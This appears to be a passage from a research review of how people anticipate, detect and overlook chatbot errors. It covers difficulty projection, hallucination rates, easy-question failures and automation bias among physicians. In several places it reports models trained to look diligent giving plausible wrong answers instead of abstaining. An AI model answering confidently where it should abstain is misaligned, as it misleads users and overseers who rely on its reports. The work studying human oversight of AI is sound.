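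The 34% alone doesn't measure projection, because the AI's disadvantage on easy problems was hard to see. Someone who split the 30 easy problems evenly would, by luck, see the AI do at least as well as people roughly three times in ten. The difference between the two presentations is more informative, but it could have a simpler cause. The black box made participants less optimistic about the AI in general, and pessimists are less likely to hand over everything. Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for participants' initial expectations, and the difference stayed about the same. Participants who thought Morgan was good at one set of problems also tended to think it was good at the other, but by the end of the training rounds no such link remained for the black box, as we would expect if participants projected less.

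The evidence that final choices improved is weaker than the evidence that over-adoption fell. These figures come from the second of two samples, which had 117 people. In the first sample, of 309 people, the black box also reduced full adoption but didn't increase the number of best choices. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to confusion about which set was harder for people, and they labeled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. Their explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the first result. The experiment also doesn't show that plain presentation always helps, because they chose success rates that made over-adoption likely. If an AI's strengths did follow human difficulty, treating it like a person would speed up learning.

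### Mistakes no person would make

People can project similarity as well as difficulty, and Dreyfuss and Raux studied this using Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey compares a parent's question with a stock of questions that have vetted answers and displays the best match instead of writing its own answer. When it fails, it gives a good answer to a different question.

Some of these failures look more sensible than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as advice on the best brand of baby food, but it is a much more understandable mistake. The researchers looked for pairs of real conversations like this, in which two users asked the same thing and received useless answers. One group of parents rated how useful the answers were, and another estimated how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand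 the question that way. In each of the final five pairs, the two answers matched on usefulness but differed widely on reasonableness.

In the main experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents saw three good answers from Dewey and then two bad ones. Half saw reasonable mistakes and half saw unreasonable ones. Expectations of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the unreasonable mistakes. Participants could then choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who saw reasonable mistakes, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who saw unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used Dewey.

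Both groups judged the same chatbot, so the extra loss of trust wasn't due to a difference in quality. Dreyfuss and Raux add that most of Dewey's answers are useful, so the parents who gave up on it missed out on helpful information. But parents who had seen only five answers couldn't have known this. The experiment doesn't show that strange mistakes are a poor guide to the quality of chatbots in general, and someone choosing among unfamiliar chatbots might reasonably avoid one that confuses car seats with baby food.

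### Do easy mistakes put people off?

In a study of 577 American adults, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that people stop using a tool sooner when it fails on easy tasks than when it fails equally often on hard ones. Such a difference should appear if people treat an easy failure as a sign of low ability.

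Participants watched an AI tool turn written instructions into diagrams of boxes and arrows. The tool failed on one, three or five of ten attempts, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then saw sketches of new diagrams. For each, they bid for the chance to write the instructions themselves and earn $0.50 if the tool succeeded. They got to try if their bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, and they paid that price, not their bid. Under this rule, the best bid is what the chance is worth to the bidder. Someone who thinks success is 60% likely and cares only about the average payoff should bid $0.30.

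Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Read as probabilities, these bids imply expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, although participants had just watched the tool succeed 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. Participants may have bid low partly because they disliked risk or doubted they could write good instructions. Still, a 40-point drop in the tool's success rate lowered the implied expectation by only 12 points, which fits the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues observed.

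The difficulty of the tasks the tool failed on mattered less. Participants bid $0.23 on average after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy tasks to make the tool seem unpredictable and so less attractive. To explain why the bids didn't show this, they distinguish alignment, which is how well a tool's pattern of successes and failures fits what the user expected, from clarity, which is how certain the user is about what the tool can do. A calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's, since it is excellent at arithmetic and useless at conversation, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know exactly what it does.

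Alignment makes clarity easier to reach, because users can generalize from a few examples when a tool behaves as they expect. But people can also learn a strange pattern if it is easy to notice. The demonstrations in this experiment were ordered by difficulty, so participants could spot a pattern of failures on simple items about as easily as one of failures on complex items. Anthis and colleagues suggest a follow-up in which errors depend on something obscure, such as unusual characters in the labels. They expect this lack of clarity to lower reliance more than a strange but obvious pattern does, but nobody has yet shown that it would.

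The result is weaker evidence against the projection account than it first seems, because the experiment was large enough to detect a penalty of about $0.05 for easy failures, but not one of two or three cents, which is as much as two additional errors lowered bids. Easy failures did lower participants' survey ratings of AI's usefulness more than hard failures did. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones.

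Average bids also can't show whether participants projected from one task to another. Someone who learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, which might leave the average unchanged. Even in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, easy failures had only a small extra effect after a single answer, while Anthis and colleagues' participants saw ten answers. Anthis and colleagues' result is evidence against the idea that easy mistakes drive people away from a tool in general, but it doesn't bear on the stronger finding that people expect an AI to struggle where people struggle.

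### Predicting an AI's choices

Projection also appears when no answer is right or wrong. He and colleagues found it in four of the nine problems they gave 300 participants in an experiment on GPT-4o's economic choices.

| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
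| Tokens wagered on a gamble, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

(In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by not cooperating, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does.)

He and colleagues describe such predictions with two parameters. Let b be the AI's bias, meaning the gap between its choice and the average human choice. A person's prediction is then

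ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × b.

The parameter r is the share of the AI's bias that people foresee. It is 1 for someone who understands the AI perfectly and 0 for someone who expects it to choose like the average person. In the giving problem, GPT-4o gave about 22 tokens more than people did, and participants expected it to give only 4 to 5 more, so r is 0.20. Across the nine problems, the estimates range from 0.08 to 0.20. Even the low estimate for the gamble overstates how well participants predicted, because r doesn't account for direction and they expected GPT-4o to wager more than people when it wagered far less.

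The parameter ρ measures how much people project their own preferences onto the AI, beyond those of people in general. The estimates range from 0.15 to 0.49. In the giving problem ρ is 0.35, so someone who gave ten tokens more than the average participant expected GPT-4o to give about 3.5 more than others expected. The same pattern held for a giving problem that participants had not faced themselves, which suggests that they were not just repeating their earlier answers. People's own generosity was a much better predictor of how generous they expected GPT-4o to be than their willingness to gamble was.

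Participants' own preferences influenced their predictions about other people about as much as their predictions about GPT-4o. On average, ρ was 0.87 times as large for GPT-4o as for people. Projecting their own preferences leads to smaller errors when they predict people, because the human average is roughly the right starting point.

One weakness in the case for a low r is that He and colleagues told participants they were predicting "an AI chatbot" without naming it, and chatbots differ widely. Out of 100 tokens, GPT-4o gave away 49, GPT-4o mini 31, Gemini 1.5 Pro 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash none. No single guess could be close to all of these, and a guess near the human average is a sensible hedge for someone who doesn't know which model is answering. The finding on ρ is stronger, because all participants were predicting the same choices, and differences between their own preferences couldn't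 have indicated what GPT-4o would do.

### When better alignment hurts

He and colleagues define an AI as better aligned if its choices are closer to those that people would want. They show mathematically that better alignment can leave a user worse off if the user misjudges the AI. In their model, the user can put effort into studying the problem and choose well, skip the study and pick a safe default, or delegate to the AI.

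Suppose the default gives the user an average loss of 1 unit, and delegating gives an average loss of b², where b is the AI's bias. A user who foresees only a share r of the bias expects a loss of (r × b)² from delegating. With an r of 0.2, the top of the range in the experiment, the expected loss is 0.04b².

| AI's bias | Cost the user expects from delegating | Actual cost of delegating | What the user does when study is very costly |
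| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.1 | 1.04 | 26.0 | Picks the default and loses 1 |
| 4.9 | 0.96 | 24.0 | Delegates and loses 24 |

The second AI is better aligned, but the user is far worse off with it. The improvement is small, but just enough to make delegation look better than the default when it is still much worse. A user who understood the AI would not delegate to either version, and so would lose nothing from the change. The reversal resembles the one Vafa and colleagues describe for a more accurate model, where the harm also comes from misplaced delegation.

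The example depends on the AI's bias being right at the point where the user changes their mind about delegating. If the AI kept improving until its bias fell below 1, delegation would beat the default and the user would gain. The experiment didn't test delegation either, so it provides no estimate of how often people cross such a threshold. The derivation still shows that a developer can't assume every improvement in alignment benefits users.

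Self-projection leads to a similar mistake, since people who think an AI shares their tastes delegate too readily. The theory implies that someone with very unusual preferences can end up better off than someone whose preferences are only fairly unusual, because the mismatch is so large that they notice it and don't delegate.

### Experience and reputation

Experience with chatbots made almost no difference to how well people predicted in He and colleagues' experiment. Participants' predictions were typically off by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. People who used generative AI at least two days a week were only 0.1 points more accurate than the rest, and the margin of error rules out an advantage of more than about three points. Paying subscribers did no better. Frequent users also projected their own preferences onto GPT-4o about as much as everyone else, although projection should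 fade with use if it comes from ignorance. Errors were about 15% smaller among the 11% of participants who copied text from the study's web pages, perhaps to ask a chatbot.

These comparisons are between people who had already chosen how much to use AI, so they can't show how using it more would affect a given person.

What people have heard about a chatbot may also continue to influence them after they first use it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 participants each work with one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Beforehand, a third of the participants read a web page that described their model accurately, a third read that they were getting a stronger model than they really were, and a third read that they were getting a weaker one. They then used the model to create an image,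 write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms.

Before starting, participants whose model had been oversold rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7, while those whose model had been undersold gave it 4.8. The gap had narrowed after three tasks but hadn't closed. The descriptions had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model's actual capability.

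Morabito and colleagues then asked what explained the changes in people's ratings on two scales, one for usefulness and ease of use and one for intelligence. They used a standardized measure on which 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For the quality of the finished work, the figures were −0.01 for usefulness and ease of use and 0.11 for intelligence, neither distinguishable from zero. Changes in the ratings were more strongly related to whether the model had met the participant's expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and to growth in the participant's confidence about working with it (0.47 and 0.36).

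These figures don't establish the researchers' conclusion that users are rating a model's description more than its performance. The figures measure changes in ratings, and someone who already believed a model was excellent has no reason to raise its rating after seeing good work. Saying that a model exceeded expectations is also close to saying that one's opinion of it went up. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores agreed only modestly with those of human graders, who also agreed only modestly with one another. Noisy grades make any real link between performance and ratings look weaker.

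The gap between the oversold and undersold groups is better evidence because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random. The gap lasted through a single session, but it may not last over weeks of use. The ratings were also general impressions of a model, not forecasts about particular answers.

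## Do chatbots fail where people expect them to?

People who expect a chatbot to struggle where humans do are misled more with some chatbots than with others. The difficulty of Dreyfuss and Raux's math problems for humans did not predict ChatGPT 3.5's errors, but studies of more models and more kinds of question have found a closer match between human difficulty and chatbot errors. They have also found errors on questions that almost anyone could answer, which people are least likely to check.

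### Human difficulty as a guide to errors

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, a series by the open research project BigScience. Some models had only been pretrained, while the rest had further training, mostly in following instructions. The models answered more than 9,000 questions, each phrased 15 ways, because one person may write "Add 3913 and 92" and another "3913 + 92 =". Software sorted the roughly 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers include refusals, admissions of ignorance and replies that don't answer the question.

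The researchers also ran a survey, study S1, to find out which questions people consider hard. Participants, mostly non-experts, attempted questions and judged their difficulty. For four of the five sets of questions, the researchers looked for a measurable feature that tracked these judgments, such as the number of letters in an anagram. For the science questions, they used people's ratings directly. They converted these measures into difficulty scores from 0 to 100, where the score is the percentage of people that participants would expect to fail the question.

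| Set | What makes a question harder | Example | Expected human failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | More digits to carry | 24427 + 7120 | 35% |
| Anagrams | More letters | Unscramble "ngiotuq" | 50% |
| Geography | A less well-known city | Largest city less than 27 km from Toronto | 92% |
| Science | People's own ratings | What light does when it shines through a diamond | 37% |
| Transforming text | Longer texts and more changes | Extract the domain from an email address | 39% |

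Models got fewer questions right as difficulty rose, and the correlation was high everywhere except for BLOOM on addition. But there was almost no level of difficulty at which users could safely assume an answer was right. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was nearly perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions and did little better on easy ones.

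Difficulty can predict errors well and still leave no safe area. In this invented example, two models each answer 100 questions at five levels of difficulty.

| Difficulty for people | Cutoff model: right answers | Gradual model: right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very easy | 100 | 90 |
| Easy | 100 | 80 |
| Medium | 100 | 60 |
| Hard | 0 | 40 |
| Very hard | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |

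Both models are right 60% of the time and do worse on harder questions. Forecasting their errors from difficulty alone gives an AUC of 1 for the cutoff model and 0.77 for the gradual one. A reviewer who checks only the answers to hard and very hard questions catches all 200 of the cutoff model's errors, but only 130 of the gradual model's 200. Ten of the 70 missed errors are on questions that people find very easy.

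Zhou and colleagues use the term "difficulty concordance" for how closely a model resembles the cutoff model. Models with instruction training had less of it than raw models, even though they got more questions right. Concordance is more useful to an overseer than the correlation with difficulty, because a high correlation doesn't mean that people could pick out individual errors. The researchers calculated the correlation from the success rates of 30 groups of questions. In the invented example, the gradual model has a perfect rank correlation with difficulty because its success rate falls at every step, while the cutoff model has a weaker one (0.87 in size, where 1 is perfect) because its success rate is the same at several levels.

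The range of questions probably explains much of the contrast with Dreyfuss and Raux's flat error rate. Zhou and colleagues tested addition of numbers with one to 100 digits and anagrams of three to 20 letters, whereas Dreyfuss and Raux used only school math. Almost any test-taker does worse on the hardest questions if the range is wide enough. Difficulty may be a much poorer guide to a chatbot's mistakes within the narrower range of work that people give it.

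### Wrong answers in place of abstentions

The early raw models often produced text that didn't answer the question. This became rarer in later GPT models and had almost vanished by GPT-4. The later models answered some of these questions correctly but gave plausible wrong answers to many others, so the instruction-trained models were both right and wrong more often than the raw ones.

Suppose an old model gets 20 questions in 100 right, avoids 50 and gets 30 wrong, while a new one gets 55 right, avoids 3 and gets 42 wrong. The new model is clearly more capable. But when the old model fails, it gives a wrong answer in 30 cases out of 80, or 38%. The new one does so in 42 out of 45, or 93%. Zhou and colleagues track this ratio:

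wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions)

It rose with the size of the raw models and with instruction training. Models also failed to abstain more often on harder questions, since they abstained about as readily on questions they could answer as on ones they couldn't.

Much of the older models' avoidance was irrelevant text rather than an admission of ignorance. Still, an irrelevant reply alerts the user to a failure in a way that a plausible wrong answer doesn't. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers caused the shift from avoidance to wrong answers by training models to look diligent and penalizing answers that hedge. That fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about tests that reward guessing.

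Leading models now differ widely in this respect. The testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates the same ratio on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, and calls it the hallucination rate. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm ran the models at different effort settings, which may explain some of the spread but is unlikely to explain all of it.

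Users of Gemini 4 Argon rarely have to anticipate its mistakes on questions like these, because it abstains on 96% of the ones it can't answer correctly. When GPT-6.2 Astra can't answer correctly, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. But how often a model abstains in such cases doesn't alone determine how many wrong answers users see, because that also depends on its accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and guesses on half of the rest gives 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, about as many as the 5.5 from a model that is right 50% of the time and guesses on 11% of the rest.

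### Do newer models find the same questions hard?

Zhou and colleagues did not test models that write out their reasoning before answering, which are now standard. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested seven of these and one older model on 160 small puzzles. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance, and the correct answer is the phone. Arthur also gave 40 of the puzzles to each of 120 people.

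People were right 84.6% of the time on puzzles that at least three quarters of the models got right, but 48.7% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin, on puzzles that at least three quarters of the models got wrong. The correlation between the share of models and the share of people who solved a puzzle was 0.67, after allowing for the puzzle's length.

That is a strong match, but some of it may come from the answer key. If a puzzle's official answer is doubtful, people and models will both appear to fail it, and the puzzles' creators had used software to keep the pairs of explanations that were hardest to tell apart. Arthur also measured how people performed, not what they expected, and people don't always know which puzzles they are getting wrong.

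In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models and a group of scientists to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and the scientists about 20%. The scientists also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The scientists were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible.

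The scientists' ratings also helped predict the models' results, with models doing better on questions that the scientists considered more feasible and less difficult. The models' own ratings were of little use. The scientists' success is encouraging because they were judging the science, not any model. But they were specialists working in their own fields. The models also failed on most questions, so the scientists were identifying the few likely successes, while someone overseeing a good chatbot has to identify the few failures. People could be good at the first task and poor at the second if models' rare failures come from something other than difficulty.

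Some chatbots clearly do fail where people expect them to. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 models 258 psychology experiments on everyday reasoning, then looked for questions where most people agreed on an answer and leading models gave a different one. In one experiment, participants saw an object under a cloth and had to say which of two uncovered objects it was. The correct answer was the bicycle, which 28 of 29 people chose. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 chose the table in all ten runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in nine. Gemini's explanation was that the cloth outlined a flat surface with four legs.

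In other cases from the same collection, models disagree with people but aren't clearly mistaken. Given the numbers 15, 39 and 35 from an unknown program, only two of 11 people thought 41 was likely to come next. Every model rated it likely in every run, because all the numbers are odd. When Fred says his new laptop cost $51, people suspect he doesn't mean it literally and give that price a probability of only about 19%, while Gemini gives it 100%. Most of the experiments have no right answer, and Wu and colleagues describe these cases as illustrative, not representative. They show that a leading model can fail where people wouldn't expect it to, but not how often this happens.

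### Easy questions that models still miss

People have collected absurd failures from every generation of models. In examples accompanying their paper, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues show that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, could unscramble "electroluminescence" but answered "mummy" when given the scrambled letters of "yummy". Such failures are easy to find if you look for them, so collections of them are a poor basis for estimating how often they happen.

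In *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google team (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure these failures more systematically by testing 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants.

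The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When the researchers required them to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 97% chance of getting each question right will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. All five models scored 100% when one correct answer per family of questions was enough, so they could do every kind of task in the exam, but not consistently.

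*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026). The same model had a 59% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, so a model that is dependable on easy questions can evidently still give wrong answers when it should decline to answer.

The exam doesn't show how often models fail on easy questions in ordinary use, because the researchers in effect selected for errors that people don't expect. An original question was eligible only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that it was simple, that people could solve it without expertise and that a failure would look absurd.

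Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. Knowing this can make errors slightly easier to predict. For example, if half of a user's questions are visual and a model gets 30 out of 1,000 wrong, 22 of them on visual questions, the error rate is 4.4% on visual questions and 1.6% on the others. Someone who predicts errors only from whether a question is visual would get an AUC of 0.62, slightly better than chance. Checking all the visual answers would catch 22 of the 30 errors, but the user would have to read about 23 answers for each error caught.

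People would also have to learn about this weakness, because their own experience leads them to expect the opposite. Counting mugs is easy for people, so anyone who assumes that chatbots find the same things easy will rank such questions among those a chatbot is least likely to get wrong.

People and models now score almost equally on at least one written test of this kind. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions, many with a trick in the wording. Nine people averaged 83.7% and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The test's makers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model. Nine people are too few for a precise comparison, but the expectation that chatbots will fall for simple word puzzles is outdated.

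### Do mistakes cluster by topic?

Schneier and Sanders claimed in January 2025 that AI mistakes don't cluster around particular topics. In their example, a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. If that were true, nobody could predict mistakes from a question's topic.

Chatbot errors are not literally random. Error rates in Zhou and colleagues' study rose with difficulty, and the errors in Humanity's First Exam were mostly visual. Even when errors are rare, they can cluster on a few questions. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026) gave five models 100 multiple-choice questions in English and Turkish. Of the 1,000 answers, 23 were wrong, all on 12 questions. Random errors would have been spread across about 21 questions.

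Ten of the errors were on two questions. The first was which human chromosome is the smallest. The answer is 21, which has turned out to have less DNA than 22, although geneticists numbered the chromosomes from largest to smallest by apparent size. The second was how likely a woman is to carry the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy if she started with a 1/2 chance and has three unaffected sons. Each son of a carrier has a 1/2 chance of being unaffected, so the chance that all three are is 1/8, and Bayes' rule lowers the probability that she is a carrier to 1/9. On every question with more than one error, all the wrong answers were the same option.

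A genetics teacher might well have expected both questions to cause errors, since students could easily make the same mistakes. The researchers conclude that errors cluster in multistep probability and in facts that science has revised. Two questions are too few to firmly support that conclusion, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. The finding that different models choose the same wrong option also rests on only five questions, but it is a reason to be careful about treating a second chatbot's agreement as confirmation.

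Schneier and Sanders are closer to the truth if "topic" means a broad field of knowledge. Wu and colleagues found that, within a single topic, the same model could match people's answers almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another, even when both experiments came from the same paper. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do badly on the same experiments, so the pattern wasn't random, but it didn't follow topic labels. In the genetics test, no model made an error in either language on 88 of the 100 questions, so a warning that a chatbot is "weak at genetics" would have been wrong about those 88.

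### What run-to-run variation does to prediction

How much a chatbot's run-to-run variation limits a forecaster depends on how that variation is spread across questions. The table shows three imaginary chatbots that each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly. The scores are for a forecaster who knows the exact chance of a right answer to each question, so they are the best anyone could achieve on average.

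| Chatbot's pattern | Best possible AUC | Best possible log loss | Errors found by checking the 20 riskiest answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 questions always right, 10 always wrong | 1.00 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| 80 always right, 20 right half the time | 0.94 | 0.139 | 10 of 10 |
| All 100 right nine times in ten | 0.50 | 0.325 | 2 of 10 on average |

Randomness makes it impossible to target checks only when it is spread over all the questions, as it is with the last chatbot. The best anyone can do there is to say 90% for every question, as Ana did for the housing charity. Experience, teaching and better software would not help anyone decide which answers to check. With the middle chatbot, nobody can predict which of the 20 shaky answers will be wrong this time, but a reviewer who knows which 20 they are can still catch every error by checking them all.

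The genetics results look more like the middle pattern. In 18 cases, a model missed a question in at least one language, but in only five of those cases was it wrong in both. So the errors were confined to a small set of questions, but whether a particular model answered one of them correctly often depended on chance or wording. The researchers ran each version once, so they can't separate chance from wording.

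Zhou and colleagues found that rewording a question can change a model's answer, even when the software always picks the most probable token. Instruction-trained models were less sensitive to phrasing than models without that training, though not uniformly. Some phrasings that worked well on hard questions led to more errors on easy ones, so a user who finds a wording that solves a difficult problem can't assume it is reliable for simple ones.

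Other mistakes hardly vary. When Wu and colleagues ran the same questions repeatedly, GPT-5.2's answers varied 72% as much as the answers of different people, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38% as much and Claude Opus's about 10%. Schneier and Sanders suggest combining a model's answers to the same question asked several times in slightly different ways, repetition that people would find too annoying to put up with. This should help with errors that come and go, but it would not have helped with the draped bicycle, which two of the three models called a table every time.

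A chatbot can also complete a task on one attempt and fail on another. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, uploaded a 60-question medical exam to 12 chatbots, three times each, and asked for a table listing eight details of each question, such as its type, score and difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a perfect table every time. GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were also perfect whenever they finished, but GLM and Kimi each failed one run completely and Gemini failed two. Someone who tried GLM once would have had a two-in-three chance of getting a perfect table and no sign that another run could fail.

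Three runs are too few to estimate how often each chatbot fails. Some of the failures also had little to do with the underlying model. Kimi, for example, hit the service's limit on the number of steps. A user can't anticipate that from the difficulty of the task, though they would notice a missing table. The same experiment also produced an error that was much harder to notice. On one exam question, four chatbots changed the examiner's label for the level of knowledge required, and only a comparison with the original exam would have revealed the change.

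## Can people recognize a mistake once they see the answer?

A user who fails to anticipate a mistake can still catch it when reading the answer. But whether they do depends partly on what they expected, because people check most carefully where they expect mistakes.

Suppose ten of the housing charity's 100 drafts are wrong, and a caseworker has time to check 20 drafts against the rules and skim the other 80. Checking catches 80% of errors and skimming catches 20%, whichever drafts they pick. If the caseworker's suspicions are good enough that eight of the ten bad drafts are among the 20, they will catch 6.8 errors on average. If they pick the 20 at random, they will catch an average of 3.2. If they expect no trouble with any of the ten bad drafts and skim them all, they will catch an average of only two.

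People least expect errors on easy questions, but many of these errors would be obvious to anyone who checked. If a chatbot miscounts coffee mugs, for example, a person can see the mistake by counting them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the more general worry that people will stop checking altogether once AI is right often enough.

### Wrong answers that pass as right

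Zhou and colleagues tested whether people can recognize mistakes in a second survey, study S2. Participants, most of them not experts, saw a question with a model's output and labeled the output correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous error is labeling a wrong answer correct, which participants typically did for 10% to 40% of wrong answers, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*.

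José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, told reporters that "humans are not able to supervise these models". That is a stronger claim than the figures support, since they imply that participants withheld their approval from between 60% and 90% of the wrong answers. But the participants' only task was to judge the output, and someone trying to finish a letter has less reason to look for faults in it.

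Participants were much more likely to accept wrong answers that were hard to check. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions, or to anagrams over a wider range of difficulty. The researchers estimate that people would expect 97% of people to fail the anagram "elmtweoascnednkg", but anyone shown the answer "acknowledgements" can confirm it by crossing off letters. Another question asked for the most populated city within 39 km of Akil. The answer is just the name of a city, so checking it takes a map and population figures. User supervision works fairly well for answers like the anagram's, though Wout Schellaert, another of the researchers, says in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that it "is not the solution".

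Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more answers to those questions, even though the models got more of them wrong. A reviewer should be more suspicious of an answer to a hard question, even if it looks just as good as an answer to an easy one. Suppose that, after a quick read, a reviewer doubts 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If the model gets 20% of easy questions wrong, an answer that raises no doubts has an 11% chance of being wrong. If it gets 70% of hard questions wrong, that chance is 54%, so the reviewer should reject the answer, or at least look it up, despite having found nothing wrong with it.

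Zhou and colleagues use the term overreliance for the failure to recognize a chatbot's mistake after seeing its answer. This failure is surprising because Dreyfuss and Raux's participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on harder problems when they forecast its success. Perhaps people stop using that expectation once they see a plausible answer. This is a guess, because the two studies used different questions and participants.

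*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar among people who evaluated several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features, and well-formed wrong answers passed as credible. They also mixed up criteria they were supposed to score separately, such as correctness and relevance. The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, so the study can't show that denser tasks alone caused the shift.

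### Physicians and AI-written messages

Professionals know more than Zhou and colleagues' participants and have more at stake. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care physicians answer 18 patient messages in a simulated inbox that supplied AI-written drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of these errors, and only one physician dealt with all four. The physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, so in roughly a quarter of cases they must have edited the draft but left the error in.

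The amount of editing clinicians do is a poor measure of oversight. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in real clinics nearly all AI-written replies need edits before clinicians send them. Many of those edits could be to tone or length, since the drafts tend to be longer than clinicians' own replies.

*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, including 141 who use software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. Of these users, 44% said they find errors in 10% to 30% of the notes. Nearly all the notes are corrected by 41% of users, and 16% correct a tenth or fewer. About half consider the errors minor or insignificant. These doctors catch a lot of mistakes, but the survey can't show how many they miss.

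### Physicians who receive wrong advice

A randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects doctors from bad advice. "Automation bias" means accepting a machine's output uncritically. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. One group got error-free suggestions, while the other got suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted the chatbot.

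Physicians who received error-free advice scored about 85% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73% for those whose advice contained errors in three cases. If the errors hurt performance only in those three cases, the loss there was about twice the average loss, or more than 20 points.

The trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of this gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include this baseline, and incorrect AI recommendations reduced their diagnostic accuracy significantly below it. According to the same review, people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, which fits what Zhou and colleagues found with anagrams and cities.

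A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), partly answers whether the Pakistani physicians lacked the knowledge to spot the errors or failed to look for them. In the trial, 72 physicians received six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and the suggestions for three cases contained planted errors. One group also had a warning system, which showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the judgments of three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the suggestions, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

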